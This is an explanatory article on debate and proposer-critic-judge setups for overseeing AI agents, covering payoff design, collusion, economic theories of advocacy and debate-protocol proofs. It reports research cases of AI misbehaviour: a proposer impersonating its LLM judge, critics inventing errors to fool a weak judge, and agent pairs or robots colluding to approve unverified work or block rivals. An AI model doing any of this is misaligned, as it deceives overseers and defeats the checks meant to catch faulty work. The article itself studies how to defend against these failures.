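# Proposer and evaluator agents with opposed incentives

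## What it means to oppose the incentives of AI agents

The designer of a system with several AI agents can set their incentives against each other, so that one agent gains when another's work turns out to be faulty. This is meant to expose errors and keep the agents from simply approving whatever they are given. For example, one agent might write a function that counts the days between two dates. A second agent then tries to show that the function is wrong, for instance by finding a pair of dates for which it returns the wrong number. A judge reads the code and the objection and decides whether the function is correct. The first agent earns a point if the judge decides that it is, and otherwise the second agent does.

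An *agent* here is a language model with a role. It receives instructions and messages, writes text, and in many systems runs tools or keeps a memory. The agent that writes the function is the *proposer*, which some papers call the generator, the prover or Alice. An *evaluator* is any agent that assesses a proposer's work. The objector in the example is a *critic* (often "Bob" in the literature), an evaluator that argues before a judge but doesn't decide who is right. The *judge* is the human or model that makes that decision, and it has no stake in which side wins. Researchers call a language model in this role an LLM judge. It reads the question and the arguments in its prompt and returns a verdict. This costs far less than a human verdict, but LLM judges make systematic mistakes.

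A full description of such a system includes its *topology* (who sends messages to whom, who sees what, and who decides) as well as its payoffs. A critic that reads only the finished function is in a different position from one that talks with the author first, even if both earn the same reward for a successful objection.

The payoffs in the example are *constant-sum*, meaning they always add up to the same total, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) built a game of this kind for mathematics problems at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. An LLM judge votes eight times on each solution. If a fraction r of the votes favours the proposer, the proposer receives r and the critic receives 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give 0.75 and 0.25. Subtracting a half from each payoff would make the total zero, and the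 game *zero-sum*, without changing either agent's best move. In practice the total varies slightly, because the experimenters also deduct reward for overlong critiques and malformed output.

Compare the payoff in *PROVE* (2026), where two agents check each other's work and both observe the same reward:

R = 10 × (1[A's verdict on B's work is right] + 1[B's verdict on A's work is right])

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the reward ranges from 0 to 20. Anything that raises one agent's reward also raises the other's, so the agents may have a *joint surplus*, which is what they can gain together by agreeing rather than both doing their assigned jobs. When the rewards are r and 1 − r, the joint surplus is zero because the rewards always sum to 1.

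In a *debate*, agents with opposed payoffs argue before a judge. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one agent argues for its answer and no critic replies. The term "debate" is confusing because many papers also use "multi-agent debate" for agents that exchange answers, revise them and take a majority vote, usually without opposed payoffs. *Multi-agent discussion* is a better name for that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) draws the same distinction, though its own "proposer-critic debate" falls between the two, because a judge decides but the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win.

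### Where the idea comes from

Assigning someone to argue the other side is much older than computing. In adversarial courts, each party's lawyer argues that party's case, and a judge or jury decides. For centuries the Catholic Church employed an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against candidates for sainthood. Military planners appointed "red teams" to play the enemy and attack their own side's plans. Security firms adopted the practice, and AI companies now use the term for people or models that try to make a system misbehave. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made opposition a training method with generative adversarial networks. One neural network produces imitation data, such as images, while another learns to distinguish it from real data, and each improves by competing with the other.

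*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treated as an empirical matter. The paper also gave formal results on what such a game could decide under perfect play. It compared debate to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can let two copies of the program play on from it and count the score. It proposed training debaters the way such programs learn Go, by *self-play*, in which the opposing roles learn against each other, often with one model playing both.

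A lawyer and a discriminator network oppose their counterparts in very different senses. The lawyer knows what the job is and expects a fee, whereas the network gets no description of its role, and training adjusts its parameters in response to its errors. A language model can be made to oppose another agent in either way, through instructions that describe its role and reward or through training.

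### How an incentive reaches a language model

A designer can try to make a model act as a critic by training it with a reward, showing it a reward while it works, or telling it to be critical without any reward. Papers describe all three as incentives, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

*Reward in training.* In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model doesn't need to see the score. Because the score measures quality imperfectly, training can produce outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. In *judge hacking*, the score comes from a judge, and the model wins approval by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer against an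 LLM judge with no critic (the "RLAIF", or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in their title), its solutions began to include passages that impersonated the judge.

Their experiments also show what happens when the training reward conflicts with the prompt. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and attacking only material flaws, while another told it to present the strongest case against the proposer. Both critics earned 1 − r. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it learned the same habit of quibbling over the wording of problems under both prompts. A proposer told to give wrong final answers likewise learned to ignore the instruction and became about as accurate as a normally prompted one. But training does not always erase a bad instruction. With a deliberately weakened judge, a critic told to mislead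 kept fabricating errors throughout training, presumably because the judge kept believing it and so following the instruction earned reward.

A model can also see its reward while it works, as a line of text after each task, and carry that text in memory to the next one. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change its behaviour a lot. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that in pairs of agents that saw points for their verdicts, both agents often came to approve work they had no means of verifying, which never happened in pairs that saw no reward. Deleting the agents' memories ended the practice at once, whereas deleting text can't end a habit learned in training.

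Merely announcing a payoff is a weaker way to give agents an incentive. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, told agents in a multi-agent discussion that they would receive 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that their goal was to maximise the total. The agents dropped correct answers under their peers' influence about as often as they did without the announcement, and in many cases more often. The models were small and are now old (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B), and they never saw a payoff arrive. Newer models gave a similar result in a different test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes to find out which ones each model preferred. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund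 a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Promising a preferred outcome rather than a dispreferred one did not improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The outcomes were things like lives saved in a given country, so the experiment did not test the effect of promising points to the agent itself.

A stated payoff seems to affect agents more when it is part of the task's calculations. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had pairs of agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how highly each claimed to value them, and subtracted a penalty for overstatement. When the penalty was large enough to make lying a clear net loss, five reasoning models almost stopped lying, but Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before answering, hardly changed. In four other tasks, the incentive only restated in words an objective the agent already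 had, and the average effect was small. Zaman and colleagues call such verbal incentives inert, which is a little strong because they used one wording per condition, they warn that effect sizes are not directly comparable across their tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded sizeably in one of the four tasks, sorting e-mail, despite the small average.

*Instruction alone.* An instruction such as "Find every flaw in this code" offers the model no reward, but plain instructions can work better than promised rewards. The same models that ignored preferred outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's study produced better texts in 25 of 28 combinations when the prompt urged them to perform well. A critical prompt is therefore worth writing, but it doesn't create opposed payoffs, and a model that has learned to be agreeable may be agreeable again two messages later. If training then rewards something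 else, the model will probably end up like the Honest Broker.

Builders therefore cannot predict how a prompted critic will behave from a trained critic's refusal to concede. Likewise, a payoff that had no effect when stated in a prompt may have a large effect when used as a training signal.

### Collusion, convergence and shared error

Suppose the reviewer of the date function approves it, and the function is wrong. There are several ways to get there.

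- Collusion: author and reviewer both earn a bonus when code ships, so the reviewer approves it unverified.
- Convergence through deference: the reviewer spots the bug, the author replies confidently that there is none, and the reviewer withdraws the objection.
- Shared error: author and reviewer are copies of one model, and both treat every fourth year as a leap year, so neither notices that the function fails for 2100.

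*Collusion* has no settled definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that intent, which matters in the legal and economic tradition, may be hard to ascribe to simple systems. Others require that the colluders jointly benefit at a victim's expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) does not require a benefit, but does require that the agents communicate, explicitly or implicitly, and that at least one outsider end up worse off. In what follows, agents collude when they are meant to check each other but act together against the purpose of the check because they benefit from doing so. Experiments often count something narrower. *PROVE* and Cahyono both record collusion when two agents accept each other's work, for any reason, although they could not have received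 the evidence required by their rule.

*Convergence* is agreement that the agents reach through deference, imitation or shared errors, without gaining by it. A well-known form of deference in single models is sycophancy, which *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes as a tendency to tailor responses to a user's apparent beliefs, often at the expense of truth. In a discussion between agents, they may defer to each other instead of a user. Wynn and colleagues found that agents in discussion changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and that an agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. In a group of one Llama and two Mistral models, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 40 to 28 per cent after discussion. Other groups improved, and some yielding is reasonable, since a lone dissenter is often wrong. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*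 (2025) tries to separate reasonable yielding from convergence by scoring how superficial the agreement was, and reports a correlation of 0.902 between that score and the rate at which agents gave up correct answers. Some of that correlation is expected because the two measures are closely related.

Agents can converge without any conversation by making the same errors, and this happens between different models as well as copies of one model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By the usual formula, n correlated votes are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation. The ten judges are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent votes, which is the figure the paper reports. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate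 judges, including judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and so overrates weaker models, especially those from its own provider.

These failures look alike from the outside. A *planted fault* is a known error that someone puts into the work to see whether the evaluator reports it. It can show that the check has failed but not why, so further tests are needed to find the cause. If the evaluator misses the fault even when it works alone and is not rewarded for approving, the cause is probably shared error or lack of skill. If it reports the fault when working alone but drops it after talking to the proposer, it is deferring. If fresh agents approve the work only when approval is rewarded, that suggests collusion. The agents have to be fresh because Cahyono's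 pairs often kept approving after learning that the reward had stopped.

Opposed payoffs are meant most directly to prevent collusion. When the two agents' payoffs always add up to the same total, no deal can leave both better off, so neither has a reason to offer one. This holds only if the payoffs cover everything the agents stand to gain. If both also benefit from something outside the game, such as finishing sooner, a deal could still leave both better off.

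The case that opposed incentives counter deference is weaker. A critic that loses by conceding has a reason to hold out, and training in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did produce critics that held out. But they also held out against correct solutions, so the training made them persistent but not necessarily better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Wynn and colleagues' failed payoff has little bearing here because it rewarded every agent for being right, so the agents' incentives weren't opposed.

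When the critic shares the proposer's error, a reward for finding faults gives it a motive to look harder, and training may make it somewhat better at spotting them, but it cannot report a bug that it mistakes for correct code. Even a critic that sees the bug must convince a judge that may miss it too. Kenton and colleagues tried training their critic on the true answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but made only slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Shared error calls for a different model or evidence from outside the argument. For the date function, that evidence is easy to get by running the function across the end of February 2100 and counting the days.

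## Setting the payoffs so that agreement does not pay

Suppose again that the judge's votes give the proposer a reward of r and the critic 1 − r. On a faulty function, r might be 0.2 if both agents do their jobs and 0.9 if they agree that the critic will withhold its best objection. Under that agreement, the proposer gains 0.7 and the critic loses 0.7. The proposer could transfer part of its reward to the critic, but the critic needs at least 0.7 to break even and the proposer has no reason to give more than that. Because the two rewards always sum to 1, no agreement of this kind can leave both agents better off, whatever the proposer transfers.

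This argument assumes that agents care only about their average reward. Two agents that dislike risk might both prefer a certain 0.5 to a contest that ends in 0 or 1. It also assumes that they value the future equally, since an impatient agent could accept later defeats in exchange for a win now. Reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward, so departures from these assumptions probably matter more for prompted agents. The argument doesn't depend on the judge being right.

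### What brings a joint surplus back

The most obvious cause is a bonus for finished work. Suppose both agents earn an extra b when the judge accepts the function, and the judge accepts it unless the critic objects. If the critic objects, the proposer gets 0 and the critic gets 1. If the critic stays silent, the proposer gets 1 + b and the critic gets b, so the total rises from 1 to 1 + 2b. With b = 0.2, the critic loses 0.8 by staying silent and the proposer gains 1.2, so any payment from the proposer to the critic between those two amounts leaves both better off. A builder who needs the bonus can cancel its effect by raising the reward for a successful objection to 1 + 2b, which makes the totals equal again. The critic then also has more to gain from false objections, so the judge has to be good at rejecting them.

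A side payment that only moves reward from one agent to the other creates no surplus, but one made as a favour does if the agent receiving it gains more than the agent doing it loses. Side payments also make a deal possible when most of an existing surplus goes to one agent, as with the bonus. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal article 1986) showed how much damage hidden payments can do. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. A supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty ones to the employer, who sees only that the pieces have arrived. An employer who can observe all payments can get honest reports cheaply. The supervisor receives a fixed wage, and so gains nothing by lying, while the worker's pay depends on the report.

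If the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two will choose whichever report pays them the most in total and split the money. In this case, which Tirole calls extreme, the employer learns nothing and would do better without a supervisor. If the employer can later observe something related to quality, tying the supervisor's pay to it restores a reason to report faults.

An LLM evaluator that earns the same whatever it reports is like the salaried supervisor. It has no reason to lie, but a small favour could be enough to change its report. Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money, and cited studies of French workplaces in which foremen sided with their workers rather than report on them. He also argued that long relationships help such coalitions, and saw this as a reason for consulting firms and for civil servants who move between posts. *Two Types of Collusion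 in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds another bargain, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. An approval from an evaluator that never ran the tests reads the same as one from an evaluator that ran them and suppressed the result, but the tool logs would show whether the tests ran.

Agents may also share a goal that lies outside the reward. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a game in which n agents know which of two answers is true. They commit to answers in turn and present evidence to a human. The human picks an answer, then randomly picks one of the agents that gave it. That agent earns 1, so the reward is constant-sum. But if every agent also slightly prefers the human to be wrong, and evidence for the true answer is slightly more persuasive, then in equilibrium all the agents give the true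 answer when n is even and the false answer when n is odd.

The last agent's choice explains the difference. When n is odd, the last agent may find the others evenly divided. It would then share the prize with equally many agents on either side, so it joins the false side because it slightly prefers the human to be wrong. When n is even and the false side leads by one, the last agent can join the true side and produce a tie. The true side wins the tie because it has better evidence, and the agent shares the prize with fewer others than it would on the false side. Earlier agents foresee this and join the side that will win. If the agents instead slightly prefer the human to be right, but the truth is slightly harder to argue, the pattern reverses and two debaters both give the false answer.

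The result requires agents that reason perfectly backwards from the last move, so it is a poor guide to how many debaters to use. But it shows that a very small shared goal can decide the outcome of a game whose rewards always add up to 1.

With three agents, two can gain at the expense of the third even if the total never changes. If three equally good agents compete for one point, each can expect a third of it, but two that team up and shut out the third can get half each. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a coalition among robots controlled by vision-language models. Two robot arms competed to collect two red blocks while a small robot car patrolled the area. One arm offered the car a share of the profit. The car then parked in the other arm's way, and the first arm took both blocks. The car also tried to get the arms to bid against each other for its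 help.

A judge with something to gain can also join a coalition. Vafaï's *La collusion dans les firmes* extends the standard model of the firm to include pacts between the employer and the supervisor. In a debate, a judge that earned more for closing cases quickly would share an interest with any proposer that wanted quick approval, even if the proposer's and critic's payoffs were strictly opposed.

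### Reviewers that swap roles

Two agents that review each other's work need no side payments, because each can repay an approval with an approval. The following example is simple arithmetic and comes from no experiment. In every round each agent writes something and reviews what the other has written. All of the work is faulty, so an honest reviewer would always reject it. An author earns 1 + b for accepted work and 0 for rejected work. A reviewer earns b for accepting and 1 for rejecting. Adding up an agent's earnings from its two roles gives:

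| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent accepts** | 1 + 2b | b |
| **Agent rejects** | 2 + b | 1 |

If b is between 0 and 1, an agent earns more in a single round by rejecting, whatever its partner does. Both therefore reject and earn 1, although they would have earned 1 + 2b if both had accepted. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the "cooperative" move is to approve bad work.

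Repetition can make that cooperation last. Suppose each agent gives the next round a weight δ between 0 and 1 relative to the current one, and that a single betrayal ends mutual acceptance for good. An agent that betrays its partner earns 2 + b instead of 1 + 2b, a gain of 1 − b. It then loses 2b in every later round, which is worth 2bδ/(1 − δ) today. Collusion is stable when this loss is at least as large as the gain:

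2bδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − b, or equivalently δ ≥ (1 − b)/(1 + b)

For b = 0.2 the threshold is 0.67. If δ is the chance that the pair will meet again, this corresponds to an expected three rounds in total. A bonus of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.33, and one of 0.05 raises it to about 0.90. With no bonus the threshold is 1, which agents that discount the future at all never reach. Swapping roles is therefore a problem only in combination with a bonus, since without one mutual acceptance gives the same payoff as mutual rejection.

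A designer who can't remove the bonus can reduce δ by changing partners often. Fixing the number of rounds in advance also works in theory. Both agents reject in the last round, so neither loses anything later by rejecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But these calculations only show which behavior is stable, and language models may not follow them. Mutual rejection is also an equilibrium, so a pair with enough reason to collude may never begin, and a pair that has begun may continue after the reason has gone, as Cahyono's agents did when their reward stopped. The thresholds also don't apply to reviewers whose reward depends on whether the work was right.

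### Why two advocates search harder than one investigator

Opposed payoffs can be useful even if nobody would collude. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for having people argue one side of a case, as lawyers and government ministers do. Searching for evidence takes effort, and a contract often can't specify what good evidence would look like, so pay has to depend on the decision instead. A single person paid this way has little reason to look for evidence on both sides.

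Tirole (1993) works through a simple version in *The Internal Organization of Government*. A decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. Searching for evidence in favour of A costs K and succeeds with probability x, and the same holds for B. If there is evidence for only one policy, the decision-maker adopts it. If there is evidence for both or for neither, the status quo remains.

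Let x = 0.6 and K = 1, and suppose a single investigator earns 10 if the decision goes to either A or B. Searching on one side is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Searching on both sides moves the decision only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so it is worth 4.8 − 2 = 2.8. The second search takes more effort and also lowers the chance of being paid, because it may turn up evidence that cancels what the investigator already has. Paying for the status quo doesn't solve the problem, since the investigator could then earn that payment by doing nothing. Tirole states that, in general, if x is greater than a half, no payment based only on the decision will make one investigator search on both sides.

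Two advocates, one for A and one for B, will give both sides a proper search. A's advocate earns a reward only if the decision is A, which happens when A's advocate finds evidence and B's does not. The probability of that is x(1 − x), so a reward of K/(x(1 − x)), about 4.17 in the example, just covers the cost of searching. The same reward works for B's advocate, so the expected payments add up to 2K, exactly what the two searches cost.

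This argument depends on the decision-maker being unable to pay directly for evidence. Otherwise a single investigator, paid K/x for each piece, would be enough. The designer of an AI system can often pay for evidence directly, for instance by rewarding every confirmed failure of the date function. The case for using advocates is stronger where no such check exists, as when judging whether a research plan is sound, and rewards can depend only on the judge's verdict.

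The drawback of advocacy is that each side has a reason to hide evidence that hurts its cause. If the advocate for A finds evidence for B and hides it, and the advocate for B finds nothing, the status quo remains even though the evidence favoured B. A single investigator tends to err in the opposite direction. If it finds evidence on both sides, it may hide one piece so that the other changes the decision and earns the reward. Tirole allows his agents to hide evidence but not to forge it. Language models can also forge it, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did when it invented errors for a weak judge. A builder who uses advocates therefore needs a judge that can check what they submit.

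Advocates are also more expensive to motivate when they can search more than once. In *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), they search in two periods. If A's advocate finds evidence in the first, B's advocate can at best restore the status quo. To keep B's advocate searching, the decision-maker must reward the status quo too, which lets an advocate earn something without effort. An unsuccessful first search also suggests that there may be nothing to find, so the rewards must be larger to motivate a second. For example, if evidence for each side exists with probability 0.8 and a search finds existing evidence half the time, the paper's formulas give each advocate 3K on average for searches that cost 1.6K.

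Beniers and colleagues show that taking turns reduces the overpayment. Once A's advocate has finished, the decision-maker can pay B's advocate for restoring the status quo if there is evidence for A, and for winning if there isn't. The drawback is a slower decision or less searching. A critic that starts after the proposer has presented its case is in the same position as B's advocate, so its reward can depend on what the proposer has shown. In training, the overpayment matters little because reward points aren't money. The greater danger is that a critic rewarded for drawn debates will learn to do nothing.

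An agent's own preferences can help. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the theory to cases where pay depends on the information provided, finds that agents who already favour one side are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. A goal outside the reward doesn't harm the search if it fits the agent's role.

### Paying agents to report a partner

If collusion still yields a joint surplus, a designer can make agreements harder to keep by rewarding the first agent that reports one. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, every agent pays an honesty deposit D when it joins and gets it back when it leaves, unless the system's manager confirms that it has colluded. A colluder that reports its group in time collects the other members' deposits, which total (n − 1)D in a group of n.

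For the two reviewers with b = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, mutual acceptance brings each of them 0.4 more per round than honest reviewing, which is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 over the whole relationship. With a deposit above 4, each reviewer therefore does better by reporting the partner and returning to honest reviewing. With δ = 0.99, the deposit would have to exceed 40.

Liu and colleagues calculate their deposit for the worst case, in which the colluders capture all M tasks and earn a profit u on each. The required deposit is then highest for a pair of colluders, at Mu/2. In their simulation, with 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each, the deposit would be 50,000 if the whole payment counted as profit. The language models mostly stopped colluding at deposits between 1,000 and 4,000. The worst case may far exceed what colluders could really earn, or the models may have reacted to the threat of a penalty without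 calculating the payoffs.

An agent might accuse honest colleagues to collect their deposits, so the scheme requires a second deposit, also of size D, from anyone who makes a report. The manager watches whether the accused behave as the report predicts, and keeps that deposit if they don't. If p is the probability that the manager accepts a false report, the accuser can expect p(n − 1)D − (1 − p)D. The size of D doesn't affect whether this is negative, because both terms are proportional to it, although Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes it so. False accusation is unprofitable only if the manager's check is accurate enough to keep p below 1/n, which is a half for an alleged pair and a fifth for an alleged group of five.

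An agent might also profit from collusion and then report it. The scheme rewards only the first valid report, and only if it arrives before the damage begins.

The colluders can defend themselves too, by making each member put up collateral that it loses if it reports the others. Liu and colleagues counter this by making reports anonymous. Each report carries a ring signature, which proves that someone in a group signed a message without revealing who, and the reward goes to a one-time address. With ten agents, they put the chance of guessing the informer at one in ten. But that figure treats all ten as equally suspect, and normally only the colluders know about the agreement. If a proposer and an evaluator had a secret agreement and one of them reported it, the other would know who had done so.

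The main simulation had ten agents, of which two to five colluded by reserving tasks for each other or by physically blocking the others. Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5 per cent of the tasks. Blocking by two colluders reduced this to 62.3 per cent, and one valid report brought it back to 70.5. The experimenters chose which agent would inform, so the recovery shows that a report can work but not that an agent would choose to make one. False accusers ended with about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest agents, because the simulated manager rejected every false report and kept the accusers' deposits of 1,000.

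In separate runs that measured how often the models chose to collude, they always did so when there was no deposit. With output randomness turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding completely at a deposit of 1,000, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did at 2,000. At high randomness, the collusion rates of these two models and GPT-5.4 all fell close to zero only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

Removing parts of the scheme made collusion more common. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63 to 85 per cent. Without a reward for reporting, GPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53 to 67 per cent, and DeepSeek's returned to 53 per cent even at a deposit of 4,000. The penalty alone therefore did not reliably deter collusion.

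When their prompts described the scheme, the physical robots also announced that they would not collude, and several offered to report others. Liu and colleagues warn that the scheme may fail with irrational agents or with agents that can coordinate outside the system. The scheme also relies on an honest manager that can recognise collusion once an informer has described it. The agents learned of the deposits from their instructions rather than through training, so the experiments do not show what agents would learn to do if these payoffs were their training reward.

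## Rules of argument under which honesty wins

Opposed payoffs make each debater try to win, but a debater may be able to win with a false answer. That depends on what the critic may challenge, how much each side can work out, and how the judge decides. Several papers prove that under particular rules the honest side can win, or can win often enough for training to favour honesty. The proofs replace the judge with a mathematical function, and each is relevant to language models only to the extent that its assumptions hold for them.

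### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

In debate as Irving and colleagues describe it, the debaters follow a single line of disagreement. In one of their examples, a debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and its opponent says Bali would be better. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or temperatures. If both sides always choose their best argument, the judge can ignore what they left out, because they would have mentioned anything that could change the outcome.

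Complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time or memory a computer needs to answer them, can be used to describe which questions a judge could decide with the help of debate. Without help, a judge with little time can decide only questions that are quick to answer. If an agent supplies a solution, the judge can also decide questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudokus. Each further round of attack and defence extends the range. Irving and colleagues proved that if longer questions may have longer debates, a judge of optimal debaters can decide any question in *PSPACE*. This class contains every question that a computer could answer, however long it took, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is counting the prime numbers below a number with hundreds of digits.

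Suppose a proposer reports the result of a 1,024-step calculation in which step 700 is false. The judge can check any one step but doesn't have time to check them all. The proposer must state the intermediate result after step 512. The critic, which knows where the error is, accepts that result and disputes the second half. The proposer then states the result after step 768, and the critic disputes steps 513 to 768. Each exchange halves the part in dispute, so after ten exchanges only step 700 is left, and the judge checks it. Misreporting an intermediate result doesn't help the proposer, because it only moves an error into the other half. A calculation with a million steps would take 20 exchanges.

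The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore called it an analogy and listed ways real debates could go wrong. People tend to judge arguments by what they already believe. Agents in training might all become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a dishonest opponent. The halving procedure also needs steps with fixed outcomes. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest proposer can choose outcomes that are each plausible but would almost never occur together.

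### Flaws that nobody can find

Now suppose the critic knows the final result is wrong but can't tell which step is false. It has to guess at every halving, so on average it reaches the false step in one debate out of 1,024 (2¹⁰). The judge would do just as well by checking a random step. The lying proposer wins the rest of the debates, and it would take about 710 debates to have an even chance of catching it at least once.

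Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that human debaters could construct such arguments on purpose. They ran debates between people before human judges and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a loophole. One loophole was to make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. The remedy, designed for AI debaters, is to save a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement. The opponent can then ask the copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, what the statement meant.

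Another loophole lets a debater win by being overconfident. If a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true, a debater that states 99.99 per cent confidence will win 98 per cent of the time against one that states 98 per cent. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced winning and losing with a score that is highest on average when a debater states its true estimate.

They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the flaw. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that quick tests show is not prime but that nobody has factored. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of the two statements is false but can't say which, because being able to do so for smaller and smaller ranges would amount to finding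 a factor.

This particular argument might not fool a judge, who could learn to distrust searches of this kind. Barnes and Christiano worried more about their physics questions because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could answer every one with an obfuscated argument that the judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. To construct such an argument, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for the subclaim and then repeats the procedure. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend its answer easily.

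A judge can't take a critic's word that "one of these steps must be wrong", because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. The honest arguments in these debates were long too. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify in full. In the complexity analogy, this shrinks the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to *MA*, which most researchers believe is much smaller. For questions in MA, an agent can write out a complete proof that the judge can check quickly using some random choices.

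### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) accepts this limit and has the proposer write out the whole argument. In the example, the critic goes through all 1,024 steps and names the false one, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation. In the paper's example of AI-written contracts, a human rater would see the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

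*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes another version, which allows for human judgements that vary. The proposer states the probability that the next entry in the computation is a 1. Both debaters then supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the entry, so neither debater can choose the outcome. This fixes the problem that chance caused in the halving procedure. If the critic thinks a stated probability is wrong, it can stop the debate. The judge then collects repeated human judgements on that one step and compares their average with the proposer's probability. If the critic never objects, the last entry is the answer.

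The number of repeated judgements is fixed but can be enormous. It is 192 × d² × log 100, where d is about 150 × K and K measures how strongly the answer reacts to small shifts in human judgement. For K = 1, this comes to more than 19 million judgements on a single step, although the constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read, treating the judge as a program that reads one bit at a time. The proposer writes down the result of every step, and the critic names one step. The judge reads that step's number, its claimed result and the two earlier results it depends on. With 1,024 steps, the number takes 10 bits and the three results take one bit each, so the judge reads 13 bits in all.

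The main theorem is that if debate can efficiently decide a question at all, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The converse also holds, except that the judge may need some fixed extra help for each length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no protocol lets the judge read far fewer than log n bits, even if the judge chooses at random what to read.

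For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20 bits, however complex the problem. This is too low for hard problems because "proportional to" leaves out a multiplier. By their formula, a computation with a trillion steps could require 43 bits. That is still very little, but the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, which could always find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters are limited, or when the judge is a language model whose workings they can't exploit.

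### Paying the critic for estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing everything out gives up much of what made debate attractive. A coding agent, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. The paper returns to narrowing the dispute step by step, but makes the critic an *estimator*, which judges how likely each part of the argument is to be true and never has to find the flaw. A debate then proceeds as follows.

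1. The proposer answers the question. The estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The proposer says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from them makes each subclaim true or false, which determines whether the original claim comes out true (1) or false (0).
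4. If the proposer said "too low", it receives this outcome minus the earlier estimate, multiplied by a weight for the round. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed. The estimator receives the opposite amount.
5. The proposer chooses a subclaim and the process repeats with a larger weight. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

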